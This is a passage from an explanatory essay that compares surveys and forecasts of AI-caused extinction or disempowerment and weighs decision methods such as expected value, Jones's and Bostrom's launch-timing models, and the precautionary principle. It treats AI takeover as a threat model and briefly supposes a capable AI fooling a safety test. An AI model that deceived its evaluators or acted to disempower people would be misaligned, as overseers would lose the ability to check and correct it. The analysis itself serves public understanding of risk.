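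Both the worried group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all mental work that matters to the economy. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being was within the next thousand years. The median answer was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. Many of the sceptics therefore also thought things could go badly, but much later.

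The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the study, who sided with the sceptics, argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. That is a fair reason for doubt, but superforecasters earned those records on questions that resolved within about two years, which are very different from this one.

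### An expert panel and a panel of machines

The institute now also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In its ninth round, in May and June 2026, the forecasters estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a slow future, in which AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

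The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasting Research Institute staff describe this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI.

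A single overall estimate requires a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%. If the risk in the remaining cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough, because medians can't be combined exactly this way and one commenter thinks the announcement misreported the panel's answers.

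The institute's Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI systems as forecasters. Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, described it in September 2026. The systems put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. They also forecast much smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. Some of those may happen, so researchers will be able to check how accurate the systems are.

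Machine forecasts on this subject call for caution. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers varied far less than those of human researchers, probably because the models were trained on the same texts, including reports of the human surveys. The agreement among the models therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence.

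| Source | Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | superforecasters | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI experts | extinction | 2100 | 3% |
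| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | people chosen as sceptics | existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | people chosen as worried | existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts, if progress is slow | over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts, if progress is rapid | over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

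### Comparing numbers with different deadlines

The figures in the last column are hard to rank because few of the rows cover the same outcomes. The researchers' surveys include a future in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines, while the LEAP question excludes that but includes a plague that kills a billion people and then ends.

The deadline can matter just as much. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 5% by 2100 and another puts it at 10% within ten years. The second figure is only twice the first, but it covers a much shorter time. To compare them, assume the risk is the same every year and call it *r*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for *n* years is then (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times.

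- For 5% by 2100, there are 74 years to get through with a 95% chance of survival, so *r* is about 0.07%.
- For 10% within ten years, the chance of survival is 90%, so *r* is about 1%.

The second forecaster puts the yearly risk at about 15 times the first forecaster's estimate. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be about 54%.

Few forecasters believe the risk is constant. Someone who thinks the next ten years are the dangerous ones, and that humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through them, could consistently give 10% within ten years and only 12% by 2100. The LEAP experts' medians for rapid progress imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. The yearly figure helps show differences that are hard to see in the headline numbers, but extending it over a whole century without asking the forecaster could misrepresent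 their view.

Reporters often misstate the deadlines in forecasts. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate caused a controversy in September 2026, wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone was more than 10% "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly in the body, but the summary at the top has "this decade", and others wrote "by 2030". His figure implies a risk of at least 1% a year if he meant ten years, but would imply about 2.5% a year if he had meant the end of 2030.

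Two expert groups can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. Saeri and colleagues found that for 18 of their 24 risks, experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if the world carries on as it is. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The LEAP experts put the chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031 at 25% or less, and most such events would kill far fewer than a million people.

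The conflict may arise partly because Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe more broadly, and partly because one disaster could count under several of the 18 risks. But the estimates may also be too high, because people who consider dangers one at a time often overestimate the probability of each. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the study's results as a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI, which nobody had estimated.

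### How the forecasters have done so far

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but some questions from the 2022 tournament have been settled. One was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this very unlikely to happen so soon. The institute found that the superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

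Later forecasts may have the same fault. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. In October it published 722 manuscripts from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Even if the Navier–Stokes claim fails, 2040 now looks late.

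Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have also given earlier dates over time. Asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a median answer of 2061 in 2016, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median answer in 2024 was 2098. The two questions are similar enough in meaning that the 56-year gap suggests many respondents had no settled view.

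If the forecasters underestimate progress, they should probably raise their estimates of the risk of disaster, since the LEAP experts think that rapid progress multiplies it by about five. But that correction has limits, because Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics already expected very capable AI this century. They doubted that it would want to kill people, that it could do so easily, and that society would fail to respond. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics doesn't resolve those doubts. Someone who is wrong about how fast AI improves could also be wrong about how fast defences improve.

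The superforecasters' record is therefore a reason to trust their low estimate less, but it does not show that the risk is higher. A commenter on the tournament noticed that some forecasters with the best recent records, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though he admitted that this was a very small sample.

Waiting will not quickly show which forecasters are right either. If a reader thinks the two imaginary forecasters, with yearly risks of 1% and 0.07%, are equally likely to be right, ten years without a catastrophe should lower the probability that the more worried one is right only from 50% to 48%. Even that forecaster gave a 90% chance of getting through those years without a catastrophe. Smaller, more frequent disasters are therefore a better test, though a forecaster with a good record on bank fraud or power cuts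 might not be good at forecasting extinction.

### The argument over p(doom)

Individuals' estimates get more attention than surveys. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. He said each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that an absurdly high number. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

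*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists other estimates. Amodei's range is 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk's is 10% to 30%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, puts the risk above 80%, Yudkowsky puts it above 95%, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, puts it above zero.

Shendruk, a data journalist, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that p(doom) isn't based on data, and calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". When a famous researcher gives a figure, she argues, readers have to trust the person's reputation because there is no method to examine. She doesn't think surveys help, since they only combine many baseless numbers into one. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone shares, and nobody can tell how much of the error in these surveys is shared.

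Harford is more interested in how people use the number. He suspects that exchanging p(doom) estimates is often small talk or a bid for attention, and he asks whether it is a way to avoid serious conversations about regulating AI. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered that people might get it from laptops and game consoles, so their forecast could have been exactly right and still useless. Similarly, a government that knows the chance of catastrophe is 10% still doesn't know whether to guard laboratories against engineered viruses or data centres against the software they run.

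The best argument for expressing forecasts as numbers is that words are more ambiguous. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates at the CIA, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The same thing happens with AI. Altman and Hendrycks both signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though Altman puts the risk above zero and Hendrycks puts it above 80%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A reader could take that to mean 2% or 40%. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra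 celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 30.4% found it "very plausible" that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. We can't tell whether these people are more or less worried than the ones who told AI Impacts 10%.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term superforecaster, similarly complained that pundits could never be wrong because they never committed to a definite event or date. He wanted forecasts to specify both. Numerical estimates can also be as uninformative as vague phrases, as with Altman's "above zero", which almost everyone could agree with.

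Shendruk is right that these numbers do not measure anything, and a p(doom) given without a defined outcome or date deserves most of the criticism. But the forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected had both, and they showed that the sceptics and the worried group held similar views about the next thousand years but very different ones about this century. No one would have learned that from words alone. Such forecasts are useful for finding where people disagree, even if they are a poor guide to what will happen.

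### Whether the probability is low

Many people describe an AI catastrophe as a low-probability event with very high stakes, and the superforecasters' estimate for extinction this century fits that description. They put the chance at 0.38% by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is less than half the average American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave an even lower estimate, but many of them still considered their own figures worryingly high.

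Calling the risk low is not a fair description of what AI researchers told AI Impacts. An event with a 10% chance probably won't happen, but nobody would call a 10% chance of a plane crashing low. Ord, Hinton and Nanda give similar figures, Irving gives 50%, and Yudkowsky thinks survival is improbable.

Experts and superforecasters think smaller AI disasters are more likely than not. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters are usually the least worried of the three groups, but on this question they were the most pessimistic.

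A low estimate may also depend on people taking the danger seriously. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. The LEAP experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could happen. Citing such forecasts as a reason to do nothing about AI would be a mistake, like a patient giving up her medicine because her doctor, assuming she would take it, said she would probably recover.

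## Methods for weighing a catastrophe against a benefit

If an AI system carried a 5% chance of causing extinction, the decision to go ahead with it would also depend on how much people would gain if things went well, and on whether they could get the same gain more safely. Different methods of weighing these factors can give very different answers from the same probabilities.

### Expected value

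The most common method is to calculate the expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a drug saves 50 of every 10,000 patients who take it and kills 2. Giving it to 10,000 people has an expected value of 48 lives, so a health service that wants to save lives should use it.

A large health service treats enough patients that it will save about 48 lives for every 10,000 of them. Extinction can happen only once, so the outcome will be either survival or extinction, not an average of the two. A gambler with good odds can recover from an early loss by continuing to play, but humanity could not recover from extinction.

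The usual defence of expected value for one-off decisions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some quantity, even if each gamble happens only once. The theorem doesn't specify the quantity, which could be a scale on which extinction is far worse than eight billion separate deaths. A lot of the disagreement is therefore about which scale to use.

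### How much risk greater wealth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses expected value to work out how large a risk of extinction might be worth taking. In one version of his problem, someone decides once whether to launch an AI that kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise makes people better off. People's wellbeing is *U*₀ without the AI and *U*₁ after a successful launch, and Jones sets the value of being dead at zero.

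Launching then has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *U*₁, while not launching gives *U*₀ for certain. The two are equal at the largest acceptable risk:

*p*\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

Using this formula requires measuring staying alive and getting richer on the same scale. American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption by Jones's figures.

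In a simplified version of his model, today's consumption, *c*, is 1 and today's wellbeing is 6. Two common formulas describe how wellbeing rises with consumption. The first is 6 + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. The second is 7 − 1/*c*, so each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Today, both formulas give a wellbeing of 6 and the same value to one extra dollar.

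If AI doubles everyone's consumption, the first formula gives a wellbeing of 6.69, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.69, or about 10%. The second formula gives a wellbeing of 6.5, so the largest acceptable risk is about 8%.

| Consumption after AI | Acceptable risk with 6 + ln *c* | Acceptable risk with 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 50 times | 39% | 14% |
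| unlimited | anything below 100% | 14% |

The choice of formula makes little difference for a modest gain but a large difference for a very large one. Under the second formula, wellbeing can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of no more than about 14%. Under the first, enough wealth would justify almost certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that many economists prefer formulas of the second kind. That preference seems right, but the choice rests partly on judgement because nobody has observed people whose consumption rose fiftyfold overnight.

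### Jones's results and the effect of longer lives

In Jones's first model, people choose how long to use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Under the first formula, which economists call logarithmic utility, the best choice is to use it for 40 years. That makes people 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under the second formula, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

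If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice under both formulas is never to start. Under logarithmic utility, that difference changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none. Jones describes the two yearly risks as "completely made up", and experts certainly can't tell 1% from 2%.

Jones's second model has a one-time risk, like the illustration. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. The largest acceptable risk is 35% when utility is almost logarithmic, but only 4.9% with the second formula. If AI brought unlimited wealth immediately, the second formula would give 7.1%. This is about half the 14% in the illustration because people in the model would have become much richer even without AI.

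The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth and the second formula, the largest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra money is worth less to people the more they already have, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other, apart from a discount for years in the distant future. If people did not discount the future, doubling life expectancy would by itself justify a risk of 1 − 100/200, or 50%.

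Almost all of the 29% comes from medicine. If AI halved the death rate but did nothing for growth, Jones's formula would still give about 26%. The argument for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on a promised medical benefit far bigger than any in the Swedish or Kenyan trials.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes AI is coming anyway and calculates how much would be worth spending to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's yearly economic output per person.

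In his main case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's national income would remove half of what can be removed. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income each year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

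Nobody knows how much safety such spending would buy, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of national income. In about two-thirds of the simulations it was best to spend at least 1%, and in one-third it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money could do little to reduce it. Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

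How convincing this is depends on whose forecast one uses. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, his formula gives zero spending if the risk over the ten years is below about 0.25%. If the risk is the same every year, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade, which would justify no spending. The AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, which would justify spending around 5% of national income.

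These figures count only the interests of people alive today. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the lowest risk that justifies any spending would fall below 0.1% per decade, which is still above the superforecasters' estimate. So a low probability can be a good reason to spend less on this danger, as long as whoever relies on it is fairly confident it is right.

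### Future generations

Counting future people doesn't automatically lower the acceptable risk. If AI would improve every later life as much as it improves present ones, *U*₀ and *U*₁ grow by the same factor, and the acceptable risk, *p*\*, stays the same.

The acceptable risk is much lower if later generations would get the benefits anyway from a safer AI built later. Suppose there are ten generations, including the present one, and consumption doubles from the second generation onwards even if nobody launches the AI now. Launching now would then benefit only the present generation but put all ten at risk. By the second formula, total wellbeing is 65 after a successful launch and 64.5 without one, so the acceptable risk falls from 8% to 0.8%.

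Jones found that giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. It lowered his cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI brought unlimited wealth without lengthening lives. When AI also halved the death rate, the cutoff rose from about 30% to above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this increase assumes that the death rate would never fall without this AI, which is hard to believe over many generations.

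Some philosophers, known as longtermists, think preventing extinction is one of the most important things anyone can do because an enormous number of people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that a democracy can't base its policy on one of the main longtermist arguments, because it implies that a government should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even at extreme cost to the present generation. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which needs no special concern for the distant future, justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

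### Who gains, who bears the risk and who agreed to it

An average can hide large differences in how much risk people should accept. Suppose AI doubles everyone's consumption. By the second formula, a person who now consumes half the average should accept a risk of about 17%, while one who consumes twice the average should accept only about 4%. Jones also argues that poor people would be more willing to gamble because extra money is worth more to them.

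But AI might not make poor people richer. Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption, and one person in ten ends up with eleven times as much while the rest gain nothing. Average consumption still doubles, but the acceptable risk falls from 8% to about 1.5% for the population as a whole, and to zero for the nine in ten who gain nothing.

Some outcomes could also be worse than death. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, objected that AI might leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude. If the bad outcome is as bad as present life is good, with a value of −6 instead of zero, the acceptable risk for a doubling of consumption falls from about 8% to 4%.

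Jones also mentions that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild or remember. For anyone who agrees, the acceptable risk is lower than the one he calculates.

Consent is harder to express as a number. A surgeon may think an operation would probably help a patient, but still has to ask her first. A company that launches a dangerous AI exposes eight billion people to the risk, and almost none of them have agreed to it. Even a large expected benefit doesn't answer this objection, just as it wouldn't excuse a surgeon who operated without asking.

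Governments impose risks on people who never individually agreed to them. They could hardly build roads or license power stations if every citizen had a veto, and one healthy person could block a medicine that millions of sick people wanted. But voters can remove a government that takes too many risks, and courts can compensate people who are injured. Neither would be possible after extinction, and most people affected by an American company's decision can't vote in the United States. This is a good argument for having public institutions, preferably in more than one country, decide how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't establish how much they should accept.

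### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how long to wait before launching an AI that far surpasses people. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might find cures for ageing and disease, so delaying it could also lead to deaths.

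His simplest model uses the same formula as Jones's, but measures wellbeing in years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. The largest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the largest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure is a calculation about life expectancy, not Bostrom's advice. It counts only people alive now, and it values a 1,400-year life at exactly 35 times a 40-year one. By the same reasoning, someone should be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once, and Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept such a bet. The formula also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people so that the other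 3% can live for 1,400 years.

His later models include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting almost exactly equals the gain. The best wait in this example is only about eight months.

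Other assumptions lead to very different delays. The table uses results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for an AI that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today. In the second column, all future years count equally. In the third, each year counts 3% less than the one before. The last column also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

| Yearly fall in the risk | All years equal | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good |
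|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch at once | never launch | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | wait 29 years | launch at once |
| 10% | wait 9.4 years | wait 11.3 years | wait 6.7 years |
| 50% | wait 3.9 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 3.2 years |

If safety research is progressing quickly, the model's answer is consistently to wait a few years. If progress is slow, the answer can switch between "launch at once" and "never launch", depending on how much people value the distant future and how good life would become. The model is therefore much stronger evidence for a short delay when research is going well than for a launch when it is not.

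Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have built a very capable system but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

His approach has attracted strong criticism. One reader complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate. Many people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and would accept a shorter life for that. Bostrom replied that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter, and that it is useful to study one part of a complicated question at a time. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means nobody should base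 a policy on the part it studies alone.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent under present circumstances. He is 58, and by Bostrom's reasoning older people have more to gain from an early launch than younger ones. His reaction is a reminder that people don't judge such a gamble only by their own life expectancy.

Another reader pointed out that AI far beyond human ability might not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that progress in medicine would make a longer delay worthwhile. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years to build such an AI if people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without it. More specialised medical AI could help slow ageing, so some of the people who seem likely to die because of a delay might be saved without the dangerous system.

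### What waiting can teach

Waiting can also provide information. Suppose an AI would double everyone's consumption, and it is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The average risk is 10%, which is above the 8% limit from the second formula, so launching it now would be a mistake. But if a test could show whether the AI is safe, people could launch it only if it passed. Expected wellbeing would then be 6.25, compared with 6 for never launching and 5.85 for launching without the test.

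The test is valuable only if people would act on a bad result. A company that has already promised investors a release date might not. The test also has to be one that a capable AI can't fool.

Information is especially valuable when a mistake is irreversible, because a society that waits can still launch an AI later but can't undo the launch of a lethal one. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits if some of its harms are irreversible. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added the option of a pause to Jones's model. He later found an error in his code and reported that pausing was best in some cases that his original table had missed.

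People who care only about themselves may want to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than is best for society. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a few percent risk of catastrophe could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. He also concluded that sharing safety methods won't always make the world safer, because someone may launch a system sooner if it is slightly safer.

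### Comparing one policy with another

Governments and companies usually make specific decisions about AI, such as whether to test a new model for another six months or whether to let hospitals buy a program that reads scans. They rarely choose between all AI and none, so it is useful to compare the benefit and risk that each decision adds.

Breast-screening software adds practically no risk of extinction, and its benefits can't count as a reason to build the next frontier model. Weighing everything good that AI has ever done against the danger of the next model makes that model look more worthwhile than it is.

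In the earlier example of the AI that doubles consumption, a successful launch would give people alive today a wellbeing of 6.5 a year, or 260 in total if they have 40 years left. Delaying the launch by a year would reduce that total by 0.5, or about 0.2%. So the delay is worthwhile if the extra testing lowers the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.8%.

If the AI would also halve the death rate from its first day, then by Jones's death rates a year's delay would lead to the deaths of up to another 0.5% of people. The extra testing would then have to lower the risk by up to about 0.7 percentage points. People who disagree about whether the total risk is 5% or 50% might still agree on whether a particular test would lower it by that much.

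The comparison also has to include what others will do. If one company pauses and its competitors carry on, the pause may hardly lower the total risk, and the company loses money. Jones describes this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A binding rule that makes every company pause could therefore be worth far more than a pause by any one of them.

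AI might also reduce some dangers that exist without it, for instance by helping to stop an epidemic. That reduction belongs in the comparison if it comes from the AI system under discussion and not from one people already have.

### Fat tails

Some critics think the usual way of calculating expected value misses the most important part of the danger. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, developed this argument for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The "tail" of a distribution is its extreme outcomes. Leaving them out makes little difference if the tail is thin, meaning that outcomes quickly become rarer as they get more extreme, but in a fat tail they stay likely enough that they can outweigh everything else.

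Suppose a disaster that kills a million people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. It adds 10,000 expected deaths. If each tenfold increase in the number of deaths makes a disaster 100 times less likely, one that kills a billion people adds only 10 expected deaths. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only five times less likely, the one that kills a billion adds 80,000, more than all the smaller disasters combined.

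The superforecasters' estimates for AI follow the second pattern. They thought an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was five to six times as likely as extinction, but extinction would kill up to ten times as many people. Even on their low estimates, extinction would account for more expected deaths than the lesser catastrophes, unless those typically killed more than about a fifth of humanity. An analysis that ignores extinction because it is improbable could leave out most of the expected deaths.

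Weitzman also argued that uncertainty makes tails fatter. People have to estimate the chance of an extreme event from limited experience, so they can't rule out that it is much higher than they think. Some common economic formulas then imply that society should pay an infinite amount to avoid such an event.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this holds only under special conditions. The answer is infinite only if one treats the loss as unlimited, and societies don't value even their own survival that highly, since they accept small risks of disaster all the time. In Jones's models death has the value zero rather than minus infinity, so the result is always finite. Weitzman's more modest point still holds. If the answer depends on how an analyst treats a few extreme outcomes, the analyst should show that dependence instead of reporting only a central estimate. The same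 applies to extreme benefits, such as a 1,400-year life.

### Precaution against the worst case

Another approach, the precautionary principle, does not rely on probabilities. In its strict form, it forbids a new technology until its supporters show that it is safe. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, criticised it in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because every option carries risks, including a ban. Banning a new drug may prevent side effects, but people who needed the drug may die. A strict reading would forbid both the drug and the ban. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

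Sunstein favours a narrow kind of precaution for catastrophes. If nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and the worst is catastrophic, it can be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Economists call this rule maximin. He adds that the cost of the precaution still matters.

Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is, so someone who applied it to everything would never cross a road. Sunstein's limits mostly answer this objection, because people know roughly how dangerous roads are, and being run over isn't a catastrophe for society. It is harder to tell whether AI falls within the limits. Forecasters do give probabilities, but their figures are so far apart that someone could reasonably say the probability is unknown.

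Sometimes both options could also lead to the worst case. If a permanent ban on advanced AI left humanity unable to stop an engineered virus, extinction would be possible with or without the ban, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either option. Sunstein's approach works better for cheap, limited precautions, such as keeping the most dangerous tests off the internet. It is hard to think of a catastrophe this would cause, and it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

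### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected value can favor actions that are very unlikely to work if the possible benefit is large enough. Suppose ten million billion people could live in the future, and an action has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making that future possible. Its expected value is 10,000 lives, so it seems better than saving 1,000 people for certain. With a large enough imagined future, acting on almost any far-fetched story about extinction would seem better than any ordinary good deed. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets a man's wallet by promising him an unimaginably large reward.

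This objection often doesn't apply to AI, because many estimates of the risk are not tiny. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. Many people reasonably insure their homes against fire, which is much less likely in any one year. Those who think the true figure for AI is one in a trillion have to argue for it.

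The problem is more serious for individual actions. A new safety law might lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. That would save about 8,000 expected lives among people alive today, a worthwhile result that a government could compare with the benefits of better roads. If we count ten million billion future people, the same law would save ten billion expected lives, more than the number of people now alive, and would outweigh the benefits of any ordinary policy. The problem comes mainly from the number of future people assumed, which is another reason to prefer Shulman and Thornley's approach when advising a government.

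One solution is to ignore any probability below a certain cutoff, say one in a million. But many risks below the cutoff can add up to a large one. Suppose a factory's smoke gives each of 100 million people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying every year. Each person's risk is below the cutoff, yet the smoke kills about ten people a year. Setting a limit on how much any outcome can be worth avoids this problem, as in the formula where wellbeing can't exceed 7. But applying such a limit to the number of lives would mean that, beyond some point, further deaths hardly mattered, which most people would also reject.

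A different response is that nobody can predict effects on the distant future well enough to calculate with them. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that almost nobody would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. This is a good reason to distrust precise claims about the distant future. It has less force against concern about extinction, because extinction has the very predictable effect that no people will exist afterwards. It is much less certain whether future people would have good lives, or whether a particular law passed today would change their chance of existing.

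## What news reports, books and films tell the public

Very few people will see a calculation like Jones's. Most learn about AI's benefits and dangers from the news, and some from a book or a film. For *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI came up in about 10% of their coverage from January 2025 to June 2026.

### How often news reports mention extinction

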